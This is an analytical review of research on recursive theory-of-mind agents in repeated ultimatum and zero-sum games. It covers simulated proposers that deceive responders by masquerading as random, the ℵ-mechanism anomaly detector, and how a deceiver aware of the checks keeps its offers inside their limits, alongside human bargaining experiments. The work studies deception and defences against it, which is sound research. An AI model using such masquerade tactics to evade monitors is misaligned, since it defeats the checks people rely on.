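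The mixture wouldn't obviously help the responder recognise a random proposer sooner, because the responder would still have to rule out a deceiver. It also doesn't protect the responder against a proposer that reasons more deeply than it does. According to *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a later chapter on the model, Camerer, Ho and Chong meant it to predict behaviour in one-shot games and at the start of repeated ones. The Poisson shares can therefore supply a responder's starting beliefs but don't determine how it should revise them.

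Alon and colleagues warn that considering several depths takes more computation, and Alon repeated this in 2026. In this game, the extra computation should be small for a DoM(2) responder, because it would only have to add the simple threshold proposers, which don't plan ahead. At greater depths, each extra level would add partners who plan, and the computation would increase quickly.

Another remedy is to let players change their depth during the game. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats deciding whether to reason about another mind, and how deeply, as a separate step before the reasoning. A responder might start wary and reduce its depth once it learns that its partner isn't trying to deceive it. Alon and colleagues speculate that some psychiatric symptoms could come from being slow to do this. In 2026, Alon listed as future work a system that monitors and adjusts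 its own depth, and a study of what makes players change depth, such as mistaking a cooperative task for a competitive one.

Some evidence suggests that people can adjust in this way. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) scanned people's brains while they played strategic games. The preprint, *A neural fingerprint of adaptive mentalization*, reports that most participants adapted to changes in their opponents' sophistication, although individuals differed considerably. The researchers could also predict from brain activity how much a person would revise their belief about an opponent's sophistication. A fixed depth therefore seems unrealistic for most people, though these findings don't show that paranoid people are slower to adapt.

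Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested language-model agents with adjustable depth. In their simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and both earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. When each agent could see only its partner's last choice, pairs whose depths differed by one level earned the maximum of 75 points, while pairs of equal depth or two levels apart earned nothing. For example, if each agent expects the other to switch after a failure, both repeat their own choices and fail again.

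The adaptive agent keeps a model of its partner at each of three depths, records how often each model is wrong, and relies on the more accurate ones. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 to 75 points. When two adaptive agents played each other and each followed the model with the fewest errors, they scored 0. A version that chose among the models at random, favouring the more accurate ones, averaged about 68 points with a copy of itself.

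These agents share every reward, so neither has a reason to hide how deeply it reasons, but a deceptive proposer does. A proposer that plans around the responder's beliefs already masquerades as one that models nobody, so a responder that reasoned less deeply whenever its partner seemed simple would be easy to deceive again.

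## A defence for the responder who cannot model the deceiver

A responder can notice that something is wrong without reasoning any more deeply. Suppose a proposer offers 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times, as in the idealised masquerade. A random proposer is exactly as likely to make these twelve offers as any other twelve, because each exact sequence has a chance of about 1 in 3.1 trillion. But these offers add up to only 1.5, and totals that low are very rare. Only about 17.4 million of the 3.1 trillion possible sequences come to 1.5 or less, so a random proposer would produce such a low total about 5.5 times in a million. (This is arithmetic from the rules of the game, not a simulation result.)

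Bayesian updating can miss a deceiver the responder can't model, because it only shifts confidence among the types of partner the responder already considers, even if all of them explain the offers badly. In their 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues add a separate test, the *ℵ-mechanism*, which checks whether any of those types would plausibly behave this way. If none would, the responder concludes that it faces a partner it can't model.

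Alon and colleagues borrowed this defence from computer security, where intrusion detection systems look for users whose behaviour doesn't fit the account they have logged in to. An intruder can steal a password much more easily than they can imitate its owner's habits. Alon and colleagues also give the example of a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. Its appearance may fool the guards, but they can notice that it eats when an ant would work, even without understanding its plan.

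The responder therefore needs no description of the deceiver, whereas *AVCORP* (2026) presents detectors trained specifically to recognise deception in language-model games.

Alon and colleagues make the test harder by letting the deceiver know exactly how the ℵ-mechanism works. They argue that the deceiver still can't evade it without giving up its advantage. A proposer that behaved exactly like a random one would pass, but the responder would then earn as much as it does from a random proposer. To profit, the deceiver has to depart from the behaviour it imitates. The argument is good when the game is long, but over twelve rounds the responder's total from a truly random proposer varies a lot, so a deceiver can keep that total near the bottom of the normal range.

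### Checking the pattern and the total

After each round, the responder runs two checks on every type on its list. The *compression check* uses the pattern of the offers, and the *reward check* uses how much the responder has earned.

The compression check uses gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Gzip replaces repeated stretches with short references to earlier ones, so it shrinks a repetitive sequence more than a varied one.

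1. The responder simulates 200 sequences of offers that the type might have made so far.
2. It compresses each one and records how much it shrank.
3. It compresses the actual offers.
4. The type passes if the actual result falls in the middle part of the simulated range.

The setting δ (delta) determines the width of this middle part. At 0.1, the responder cuts off the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated results and accepts the middle 80%. At 0.3, it accepts only the middle 40%. In the paper's text, a sequence passes if it is above the lower limit *or* below the upper one, which would let everything through. The published algorithm correctly requires both.

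Alon and colleagues also describe a simpler test of pattern, which counts how often each offer appears. A type passes if, for every possible offer *a*,

|*F*(*a*) − *P*(*a*)| ≤ δ × *P*(*a*),

where *F*(*a*) is the share of rounds in which the proposer offered *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that this type would offer it. The test assumes that each offer is independent of the earlier ones, so it doesn't suit threshold proposers.

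The test also works badly for a random proposer in such a short game. With eleven possible offers and twelve rounds, the most even sequence has one offer twice and each of the others once, and it passes only if δ is at least 0.83. With δ at 0.9, a random proposer would pass at the end of about one game in 1,200. Alon and colleagues recognise that the test is unreliable for short sequences and let δ change from round to round.

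Gzip has a different weakness. It detects repetition but doesn't measure the size of the offers, so eleven offers of 0.1 compress about as well as eleven offers of 0.9. The reward check covers this gap. The responder again simulates 200 games against each type, this time including its own answers, and adds up what it would have earned by that point. The setting ω (omega) determines which totals count as normal, in the same way as δ. The reward check doesn't detect repetition, so a proposer that offered 0.5 every round would look normal on total reward but would fail the compression check for a random type.

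The table below applies the reward check to the idealised masquerade. The ranges are the totals that count as normal for a random proposer, calculated exactly for a responder that accepts every offer. In the simulations they would vary slightly, because the responder estimates them from 200 samples.

| Round | Offer | Responder's total | Normal range at ω = 0.1 | Normal range at ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
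| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The deceiver fails in round 3 at the looser setting and in round 2 at the tighter one.

If a type fails either check after any round, the responder permanently crosses it off its list. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that a proposer's type can't change during a game. The alarm goes off once the list is empty.

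In this example, the opening offer also rules out both threshold types. At a choice noise of 0.1, a threshold proposer opens with 0.3 or less about 95% of the time, so a responder who receives 0.4 has earned more than either type would be expected to give. The generous offer that makes the proposer look random therefore leaves the responder with only the random type to test, and the deceiver has to keep passing as that type.

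Until the alarm goes off, the responder plans as it did before, using its Bayesian beliefs and ignoring which types it has crossed off. It could therefore keep acting on a strong belief that the proposer is random even after crossing off the random type, as long as one of the threshold types still passes.

### Refusing for good

Once the alarm goes off, the responder refuses every offer for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*, a strategy in which a player responds to a single breach of cooperation by never cooperating again. Alon and colleagues chose it partly because of earlier work on irritation in a repeated trust game, where a very irritated player stops cooperating altogether.

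The responder gains nothing from carrying out this threat. The threat helps it only if the proposer foresees the refusals and makes better offers to avoid them.

The DoM(1) proposer can foresee them because it simulates the responder, including both checks. Suppose that ω is 0.3 and that the responder accepts everything until the alarm. A proposer with a threshold of 0.1 could offer 0.3 and then 0.1, triggering the alarm in round 2. Its payoff above its threshold would be 1.4. If it instead kept the responder's total just inside the normal range for eleven rounds, giving away about 4.9 units, and then offered 0.1 in the last round, its payoff would be 5.8. It therefore has a strong reason to stay within the limits.

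A proposer with a threshold of 0.5 has much less to lose, so a threat that disciplines another deceiver may barely affect it. It would earn 0.6 by triggering the alarm in round 2 and 1.0 by staying within the limits for the whole game. These figures leave out the compression check and the responder's own mistakes, both of which make it harder to stay within the limits.

The alarm cannot deter either proposer in round 12, because the responder has no later offers to refuse. The responder's punishment is therefore weakest when a deceiver has the least reason to keep up its disguise. Alon and colleagues say that the defence still needs to guard against last-minute betrayal.

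The threat is credible only because Alon and colleagues built it into the responder. If the responder could change its mind, the threat would stop being credible, as in Selten's chain-store argument. Kreps and Wilson needed only a slight doubt about the responder to restore such a threat, but here the proposer is certain that the responder will be stubborn once the alarm goes off. That certainty is a strong assumption, and it isn't clear how a responder could convince a real proposer of its commitment before the game begins.

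### What the deceivers did

With the defence in place, both DoM(1) proposers still hid their true type by pretending to be random, but they had to plan around the checks. They could no longer settle on one low offer, so they varied their offers to pass the compression check and raised some of them to pass the reward check. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

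In Alon and colleagues' first example, with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the proposer's total reward to the responder's fell by more than 40%. Even so, the deceivers eventually triggered the alarm. With δ at 0.3, the proposer with the lower threshold triggered it after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the defence.

The defence can lower the ratio of the proposer's earnings to the responder's while also reducing what the responder earns. In the idealised masquerade without a defence, the proposer gets 10.5 units and the responder 1.5, a ratio of 7. If a proposer made the same offers and the alarm went off after round 3, the proposer would get 2.4 and the responder 0.6, a ratio of 4. The ratio would be 43% lower, but the responder would earn 60% less. In their earlier preprint, Alon and colleagues called the outcome "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)",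 a qualification they dropped from the published paper.

Alon and colleagues tested whether the responder gained by measuring its average reward per round at five values of each setting. They compared this with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1, the amount a fully deceived responder accepts each round.

Most settings improved on this figure against the deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, and the best doubled it to about 0.2 per round, or 2.4 units over the game. This is still less than the 3.5 or 4 units that a DoM(0) responder can get from an ordinary threshold proposer by refusing low offers.

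Comparing the responder's reward with the sucker payoff also makes the defence look better. Alon and colleagues' estimate of this deceiver's gain without the defence corresponds to an average offer of about 0.3. By that estimate, a defended responder who gets 0.2 is worse off than an undefended one who accepts everything. The paper gives this reading some support, since it reports that some settings don't substantially harm the responder compared with the undefended game, while others reduce its reward by more than 50%. The simulations therefore show fairly clearly that the defence limits the deceiver's gain, but they are much weaker evidence that the responder ends up with more money.

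Against the deceiver with a threshold of 0.5, the responder got more than 0.1 per round only when both settings were at 0.1. With any other combination, the alarm went off quickly and the responder averaged less than the sucker payoff. The deceiver's reward also fell substantially. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, because the proposer would rather not engage than make offers it considers too high. But a proposer in this game can't leave. Instead, it sets off the alarm, and both players earn nothing for the remaining rounds.

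The deceiver with the lower threshold also set off the alarm, which is harder to explain. Alon and colleagues report that it continued until continuing would have required offers that didn't benefit it. But a proposer with a threshold of 0.1 benefits from any accepted offer below 0.9, and the reward check shouldn't require offers that high. The deceiver may have misjudged the limits, which depend on the responder's random samples, or its planner may not have searched far enough ahead.

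The published paper and the earlier preprint also differ on which check caught the deceivers. In the published paper, the alarm in the first illustrated run goes off because the responder has earned too little, whereas in the preprint, the alarm in what appears to be the same run goes off because too many offers were repeated. Across all settings in the published paper, the reward check usually fires first unless its limits are wide. According to an appendix, the deceiver with the lower threshold is more likely to fail the compression check early, perhaps because it will make higher offers but tends to repeat them. The other deceiver is more likely to fail the reward check early, since it has little room to raise its offers.

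### When the proposer really is random

The defence also punishes honest partners. Alon and colleagues tested it with truly random proposers and found that the responder wrongly raised the alarm in somewhat less than half of the games at the loosest settings and in almost all of them at the tightest. Even with loose settings, the average reward from a random proposer fell from 0.5 per round to about 0.4, a loss of around 1.2 units over the game.

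Many of these false alarms follow from the design. If the responder accepts only the middle 80% of simulated totals, a random proposer's total has about a 20% chance of falling outside that range after any given round. At ω = 0.3, the chance is about 60%. The table above shows how early this can happen. A random proposer passes the reward check at ω = 0.3 only if its first offer is between 0.3 and 0.7, so it fails in round 1 more than half the time. Since the responder repeats the check after every round and never restores a type it has ruled out, one unusual total is enough to exclude the proposer's true type for the rest of the game.

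The headline result, a fall of more than 40% in the reward ratio, comes from a run at this value of ω. A responder that used these settings with every proposer would mistakenly end most of its games with random proposers.

The responder loses more from a false alarm than from reacting the same way to a deceiver, because refusals can't deter a random proposer. If the responder starts refusing in round 4, it gives up nine offers that average 0.5, or 4.5 units in total.

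The defence is therefore worth having only if deceivers are common enough. Suppose that it raises the responder's payoff by 0.1 per round against a deceiver with a low threshold and lowers it by 0.1 against a random proposer. The gains and losses cancel out if the two are equally common. This calculation favours the defence, because it uses the sucker payoff as the baseline and leaves out the deceiver with a high threshold, against whom the responder usually gains nothing. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the ℵ-mechanism is too aggressive and that no single setting is best against all three proposers. They propose letting the responder learn its settings from experience.

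This comparison did not include ordinary threshold proposers, so it is unclear how often the responder would raise a false alarm against them. When the noise is low, it would probably do so less often than against random proposers, because an ordinary threshold proposer behaves almost the same way every time, and a result that most of the simulations share falls within the normal range.

Two inconsistencies in the paper make these results harder to judge. The smaller is the number of games in each average, which is 50 in the text but 20 in a caption. With 20 games, the average reward from a random proposer would vary by about 0.02 by chance, and by more when false alarms cut some games short. The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is probably too large to be due to chance, but differences between neighbouring settings could be.

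The other inconsistency is more important, because it concerns whether a small ω means tight or loose limits. The algorithm cuts off the lowest and highest shares of the simulated totals, so a small ω cuts off little and leaves the limits loose. Two captions are consistent with this, but the main text and the caption for the reward results describe a small ω as tight. According to the same caption, the best combination against the deceiver with a low threshold is a loose compression check with a "tighter" reward check and a small ω.

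If the value is right and the description wrong, the best defence against this deceiver uses loose limits on both checks, which also cause the fewest false alarms. If the description is right, the best defence against the deceiver also often punishes random proposers. The first reading seems more likely given the algorithm, but only the original data or code could settle it.

(The meaning of δ depends on the test. A larger δ makes the compression check stricter, but it makes the simpler frequency test more lenient.)

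The earlier preprint describes the responder's average reward against the two deceivers as ranging from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round, depending on the settings. The published paper reports a best result of about 0.2 against the deceiver with the lower threshold and mostly less than 0.1 against the other. Either one of these descriptions is wrong, or Alon and colleagues reran the simulations and the results depend heavily on details that changed between versions.

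### Gentler responses

Permanent refusal is a very severe response to a test that is wrong so often. Alon and colleagues point out that a partner may have departed from normal behaviour by accident, in which case endless retaliation is misplaced. They also note that a warning might be enough if the players could talk, but the players in these simulations have no way to send one.

A temporary punishment would limit the damage from false alarms. The earlier preprint mentions tit-for-tat, which answers each uncooperative move with one of its own and then forgives, but Alon and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose a proposer normally offers 0.4 and considers dropping to 0.1 for one round. The responder would accept the low offer, refuse the next two and then return to normal. The proposer gains 0.3 from the low offer at any threshold. If its threshold is 0.1, it loses 1.0 from the two refusals,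 so it does better to keep offering 0.4. A proposer with a threshold of 0.5 loses only 0.2 and would still make the low offer, so the responder would need to refuse four offers to deter it.

With a random proposer, the responder loses 1 unit on average if it refuses two offers after a false alarm, compared with 4.5 units if it refuses every offer from round 4 onward. A short punishment could therefore deter the proposer that has more to gain from agreement, with a much smaller loss to the responder. This would require changing the ℵ-mechanism, because the responder currently never restores a type it has crossed off.

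Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits the proposer's behaviour. A responder could then react mildly to a slightly unusual total and strongly to one expected only five times in a million. This seems the most promising change, since the present test treats both totals the same way.

The responder could also react to the alarm by trying to understand its partner, either by trying different answers to build a new model of the proposer or by reasoning more deeply. Alon and colleagues warn that deeper reasoning could lead to an arms race that consumes a lot of resources, and that a clever proposer could manipulate a responder that was trying to learn. They also observe that security systems sometimes need to test a user actively, which the ℵ-mechanism doesn't do. In the ultimatum game, a trial refusal would not be enough, since a deceiver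 can answer it with a lower offer.

An alarm doesn't show that the partner is deceptive. It can also go off because the responder's starting assumptions are wrong, or because the partner makes more mistakes or reasons less deeply than the responder expects. The DoM(2) responder that mistakes a simple threshold proposer for a random one might notice from its low income that something was wrong. But if it then refused every offer, it would earn nothing instead of a little. It would do better to add the shallower types to the list of partner types it considers.

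Even an overly generous partner can set off the alarm. The reward check has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a proposer that offered 0.9 every time would fail it at ω = 0.1 after two rounds. The responder would then refuse 0.9 for the rest of the game and end with 1.8 units when it could have had 10.8. Alon and colleagues note that one could set the reward check to respond only to low rewards, although a proposer that repeated the same generous offer would still fail the compression check.

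A responder using this defence hesitates to trust generosity completely, because it could be part of a longer deception. The danger is small in this version of the ultimatum game, since the responder keeps whatever it has already accepted, even if the proposer turns greedy in the last few rounds. Trusting generosity would be much riskier in an investment game, where a player who has come to trust a partner might hand over a large sum.

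### The same defence in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues also tested the ℵ-mechanism in the game where one player picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column. This time they protected the DoM(1) row player, which had deceived a shallower opponent and now faced one that reasoned more deeply.

One of the game's two tables looks like this. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the opposite.

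| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

With this table, an honest row player would choose the top row, and the deceiver opens with the bottom one to suggest that the other table is in use. A deceived DoM(0) column player then chooses left and loses 4. (The text at one point names the middle column as the losing one, but the payoff table shows that it is the left.)

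A DoM(2) column player expects this trick and chooses the right column. It then gains 2 each time the row player chooses the bottom row. The DoM(1) row player can't model such an opponent, so it attributes the column player's choices to choice noise and keeps losing.

With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that a DoM(0) column player would hardly ever choose this way. It relies on the frequency test, because neither player learns its payoffs until the end and so it can't use the reward check. The frequency test suits this game better than the ultimatum game because a DoM(0) column player's choices are highly predictable.

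After the alarm, the row player uses *minimax*, which means choosing the row whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoff is 0 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so the row player switches to the top, the move it would have made if it had been honest. The column player would now lose 2 by staying on the right, so it moves to the middle. Both players get 0 from then on, which ends the row player's losses.

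This response is much easier to justify than permanent refusal. Choosing the top row guarantees the row player at least 0 per round, whatever the column player does. In the ultimatum game, permanent refusal also guarantees the responder 0, but accepting every offer would always earn it at least as much.

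## How people behave as responders

Human responders sometimes refuse money even in a single round with a stranger, when refusing can't earn them anything later. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers.

Many of these offers were close to an even split, so responders must have refused low offers much more often than that. *Social preferences across different populations*, citing earlier surveys, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. Refusal rates vary between experiments. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, 24 participants refused 42% of very unfair offers, 13% of moderately unfair ones and 1% of fair ones.

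The rejection rate also depends on how researchers collect responses. Some ask responders to name their lowest acceptable offer in advance, and Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this raised rejection rates by about 13 percentage points compared with asking them to respond to an actual offer.

Responders seem to care more about their share of the money than about the amount they receive. In the meta-analysis, making the sum 48% larger reduced refusals only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. By that estimate, a responder offered 30% of $14.80 ($4.44) would be about as likely to refuse as one offered 31% of $10 ($3.10).

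### Inequality, punishment and expectations

People may refuse low offers because they dislike unequal outcomes. Refusing $2 out of $10 replaces an 8–2 split with an equal 0–0 split. They may also want to punish the proposer for treating them badly, or they may be comparing the offer with what they expected to get.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ultimatum game with the *impunity game*, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Participants refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game. This is good evidence that refusals aren't usually just expressions of anger, made regardless of the consequences. It doesn't show whether responders want to punish the proposer or reduce inequality, because refusing in the impunity game leaves the proposer unpunished and makes the outcome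 more unequal.

*Reciprocity models revisited* tested whether responders care only about the outcome of an offer. The proposer could offer the same 8–2 split in each of twelve small games, which differed in what else the proposer could have offered. If responders cared only about the outcome, they would have refused the split equally often in every game. Their refusal rates differed between games, so they must also have considered the proposer's alternatives.

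Responders' expectations also affect whether they refuse an offer. *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* reports that participants refused more unfair offers from a group they expected to be generous than from one they expected to be mean, but their expectations made no difference to how they answered fair offers. A feeling of ownership can also make responders refuse more often. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review, describes a study in which responders who had worked for the money refused more unequal offers than those who had been given it.

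People's answers also change with experience. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. As responders gained experience, they accepted more high offers and refused more low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been high. Cooper and Dutcher conclude that a preference for reciprocity fits the data best.

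This could work against a proposer that tries to look random by opening with 0.4 and then offering 0.1, because a human responder might come to expect more after the first offer and resent the second. Cooper and Dutcher's participants kept changing partners, so the effect could be weaker or stronger when the same proposer makes both offers.

### When refusing changes the next offer

Na, Chung and colleagues (2021), including Dayan, ran the human experiment closest to the simulations, reported in *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*. They scanned the brains of 48 people who played 40 rounds as responders against each of two teams. In every round, a different team member appeared to offer the participant part of $20, but a computer program made all the offers. The teams differed in how they reacted to the participant's responses.

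- The *responsive* team raised its next offer by $0, $1 or $2 after a refusal, each with equal probability, and lowered it in the same way after an acceptance. Its offers stayed between $1 and $9.
- The *unresponsive* team made random offers that averaged about $5, whatever the participant did.

Both teams opened with $5. Na and colleagues told participants that there were two teams, but not how they differed.

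The responsive team resembles a threshold proposer, except that accepting a low offer doesn't permanently cap later ones. If the program cuts off any increase at $9, the best simple plan in a long game is to refuse $7 or less and accept $8 or $9. This earns about $4.20 per round, because the responder has to refuse about half the offers to keep them high. Accepting everything from this team would soon bring in only about $1 per round. With the unresponsive team, accepting everything is best and earns about $5. (These are calculations from the rules, not results.)

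Participants learned to push offers up. The responsive team's offers averaged $5.90, compared with $4.80 from the unresponsive team. Na and colleagues repeated the study online with 1,342 people and 30 rounds per team, and the averages were $6.00 and $5.00. The table shows how often participants refused offers of different sizes.

| Offer out of $20 | Laboratory, unresponsive team | Laboratory, responsive team | Online, unresponsive team | Online, responsive team |
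|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–3 | 87% | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| $4–6 | 45% | 66% | 59% | 67% |
| $7–9 | 8% | 28% | 15% | 47% |

The bottom row shows the clearest sign of strategic rejection. Participants rarely refused $7–9 when refusing achieved nothing, but they refused it much more often when doing so could raise the next offer. People who refused offers only for being unfair would have had no reason to treat the two teams differently.

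The figures for low offers are harder to compare. Only 23 of the 48 laboratory participants ever received an offer of $1–3 from the responsive team, because its offers fell that far mainly for people who accepted often. The lower refusal rate for these offers may therefore partly reflect who received them. The difference between the teams was also not statistically significant in the laboratory.

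Laboratory participants refused 51% of offers from the responsive team and 49% from the unresponsive one, but they may still have treated the teams differently. The responsive team's offers rise after refusals and fall after acceptances by the same average amount, so anyone who keeps the offers roughly steady in the middle of the range has to refuse about half of them. An overall refusal rate therefore may not show whether someone is bargaining, punishing or guessing.

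By a rough calculation, those refusals lost laboratory participants about two fifths of the money they could have had by accepting every offer from the unresponsive team. Participants probably refused some offers because they were unfair, as people also do in single-round games. But many also believed that they could influence the team. On a scale from 0 to 100, laboratory participants rated their control over the unresponsive team at 44 on average, when it was actually zero, and their control over the responsive team at 66. The online ratings were 26 and 58, so the false sense of control was weaker there but didn't disappear.

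The online study may exaggerate how badly people played against the unresponsive team, because Na and colleagues excluded 143 people who had accepted or refused every offer from at least one team. This rule removed anyone who correctly accepted every offer from the unresponsive team.

### How far ahead people plan

To work out how participants decided, Na and colleagues fitted several models to their choices. Each model assumes that people have an internal norm for what they should be offered, and that they dislike offers that violate it. The norm adjusts after every offer:

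*f*(new) = *f*(old) + *ε* × (*s* − *f*(old)),

where *f* is the norm, *s* is the offer and *ε* is how quickly the person adapts. The models differ in how many future offers the person considers. When planning ahead, the person expects a refusal to raise the next offer by an amount δ and an acceptance to lower it by δ. Na and colleagues call δ the *expected influence* (it has nothing to do with the δ in the ℵ-mechanism). Each further round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 20%.

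One example is a responder who looks two rounds ahead and has an expected influence of $1.33, the laboratory average for the responsive team. For simplicity, the example assumes they care only about money.

- If the offer is $5, accepting is worth 5 + 0.8 × 3.67 + 0.64 × 2.34 = $9.43. Refusing is worth 0.8 × 6.33 + 0.64 × 5 = $8.26, so they accept.
- If the offer is $3, accepting is worth $4.98 and refusing is worth $5.38, so they refuse.

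A responder who ignored the future would accept both offers. A dislike of norm violations makes the responder refuse some higher offers as well.

The model that looked two rounds ahead predicted 84% of laboratory participants' choices with the responsive team and 90% with the unresponsive one. It fitted better than models that looked one round ahead or not at all, and looking further ahead barely improved the fit. Na and colleagues left out the first five rounds, when people were still exploring, and the last five, when they had less reason to push offers up. The results therefore don't show how people first worked out which team they were facing, a step that matters a lot in the simulations.

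People with a higher expected influence got better offers from the responsive team, with a correlation of 0.78 in the laboratory and 0.50 online. But the average expected influence of $1.33 was too high, since offers moved by an average of $1 at most. For the unresponsive team, the average expected influence was $0.98 in the laboratory and $0.90 online, when it should have been zero. Participants adjusted their behaviour to the team they faced, but by much less than the real difference between the teams.

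The brain scans were consistent with planning. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that responds to how much people value their options, followed the combined value of present and future offers but not the values from the model that ignored the future.

These results don't show that participants were thinking about other minds. In Na and colleagues' model, a person predicts how offers will change without considering what the proposer believes or wants, which is closest to the DoM(0) responder. The same two-round model also fitted best for 27 other participants who were told they were playing a computer. Na and colleagues suggest that an interactive POMDP could show whether people think their partners are modelling them.

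### Would people fall for the masquerade?

Na and colleagues' participants kept refusing random offers throughout the game, whereas a DoM(0) responder stops refusing once it believes that the offers are random. This suggests that people may be harder to deceive than a DoM(0) responder, although the unresponsive team's offers were truly random and weren't meant to deceive anyone.

If people refused $2 from a disguised proposer as often as the laboratory participants refused low offers from the unresponsive team, the proposer would keep $18 only 13% of the time and average $2.34 per round. If it offered $8 instead, it would keep $12 about 92% of the time and average about $11.

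One reason to doubt this prediction is that, in Na and colleagues' model, a long run of low offers lowers the offer the responder considers normal. With the average laboratory settings for the unresponsive team, ten offers of $2 in a row would lower this norm from $8.84 to about $2.20, and the responder would then hardly mind $2. The proposer would have gained because the responder got used to low offers, even if the responder had no false belief about the proposer's type.

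By contrast, Cooper and Dutcher found that responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience. The two results come from different conditions, with partners who varied in generosity, and neither study tested consistently very low offers. That test would be simple to run and would show whether a deceptive proposer needs to disguise its intentions at all.

Overestimating one's influence can also be a reasonable mistake. *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* argues, based on a different task, that failing to notice real control can lead to larger losses than trying to exert control one doesn't have. The same is often true in the ultimatum game. In the earlier twelve-round example, a responder who wrongly accepted everything from a threshold proposer lost about three times as much as one who wrongly held out against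 a random proposer.

### Delusional thinking and borderline personality disorder

*Computational Mechanisms Underlying Illusion of Control in Delusional Individuals* (Na, Blackmore and colleagues, 2022) compared people with a high and a low tendency to delusional thinking in a task of this kind. The high-tendency group reported more control over the unresponsive partners. In the low-tendency group, reported control over responsive partners correlated with the expected influence inferred from people's choices. This correlation was weaker in the high-tendency group, so their beliefs about their control were less closely connected to how they played.

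This supports only part of Alon and colleagues' account of over-mentalising. An exaggerated sense of control resembles the DoM(2) responder's slowness to recognise a random proposer. But it should protect people from that responder's worse mistake, accepting a threshold proposer's low offers, because someone who expects refusals to work will keep refusing.

The comparison isn't exact, because delusional thinking covers more than paranoia and people can believe they have influence without reasoning deeply about anyone. People who score high on a questionnaire may also differ from patients. *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism* used the same controllability task, among other measures, to compare 56 people with diagnosed autism to online groups who reported many or few autistic traits. Self-reported and diagnosed autism diverged. The same could be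 true of delusions, so studies of the general population can't replace studies of patients.

Psychologists have also linked borderline personality disorder to over-mentalising. *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder* includes a small meta-analysis of four studies that compared how often people with the disorder, or features of it, and people without refuse offers. The average difference was 0.05 standard deviations and wasn't significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.38, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

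A similar refusal rate isn't strong evidence against Alon and colleagues' theory. If an experiment mixes different kinds of proposer, an over-mentaliser could refuse too many random offers and too few of a threshold proposer's, leaving their overall refusal rate about the same. If people get a new partner every round, neither mistake has much time to develop. To test the theory, researchers need to know how people respond to each kind of proposer over many rounds.

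### Refusing in front of others

A refusal can also influence people outside the original bargain. In the task Na and colleagues designed, a refusal changed the next team member's offer. They reasoned that someone who accepts any offer becomes known for it, and that later partners will then offer less.

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes an experiment that tested this more directly. Responders held out for more when new proposers could see which offers they had accepted and refused in the past than when proposers couldn't. This matches the evolutionary model of Nowak and colleagues, in which accepting a low offer hurts the responder once others hear about it. The result also shows that people understand the value of a tough reputation and don't need generations of selection to discover it.

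In *Reputations and fairness in bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) paired the same two people for repeated rounds, as in the simulations. With a fixed opponent, a responder can refuse an offer both to punish the proposer and to get a better offer next time. Fehr and Fischbacher's design separates these motives better, because refusing a low offer punishes the proposer equally whether or not later proposers learn of the refusal.

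People will also refuse money to teach an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make offers. These participants refused more unfair offers than others, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them their answers would no longer train anything.

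In the first of these results, people reject offers strategically even when the better offers go to others. A simulated responder that maximizes only its own money would have no reason to give up money to improve other people's offers. The second result is harder to explain as strategy, because the later refusals couldn't teach the AI anything. Habit seems more likely. This result also means that researchers who train an AI on people's answers may be measuring how people want the AI to behave rather than how they would normally respond.

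### Irritation

People sometimes stop cooperating because a partner has annoyed them, without having worked out that stopping will earn them more. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, by Hula and colleagues, includes this behaviour in its analysis of a repeated investment game played by healthy volunteers and patients. A player may become irritated when their partner appears to defect, and cooperation can then break down suddenly. Players who don't anticipate their partner's irritation can lose a lot of money.

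Irritation could make a threat to refuse believable even when refusing means losing the offered share. An irritable responder may refuse even in the last round, and a proposer who knows this will be more careful, as with the stubborn type in Kreps and Wilson's model. Alon and colleagues' ℵ-mechanism also ends cooperation, but only with a partner the responder can't model, whereas a greedy partner can irritate a person who understands that partner well.

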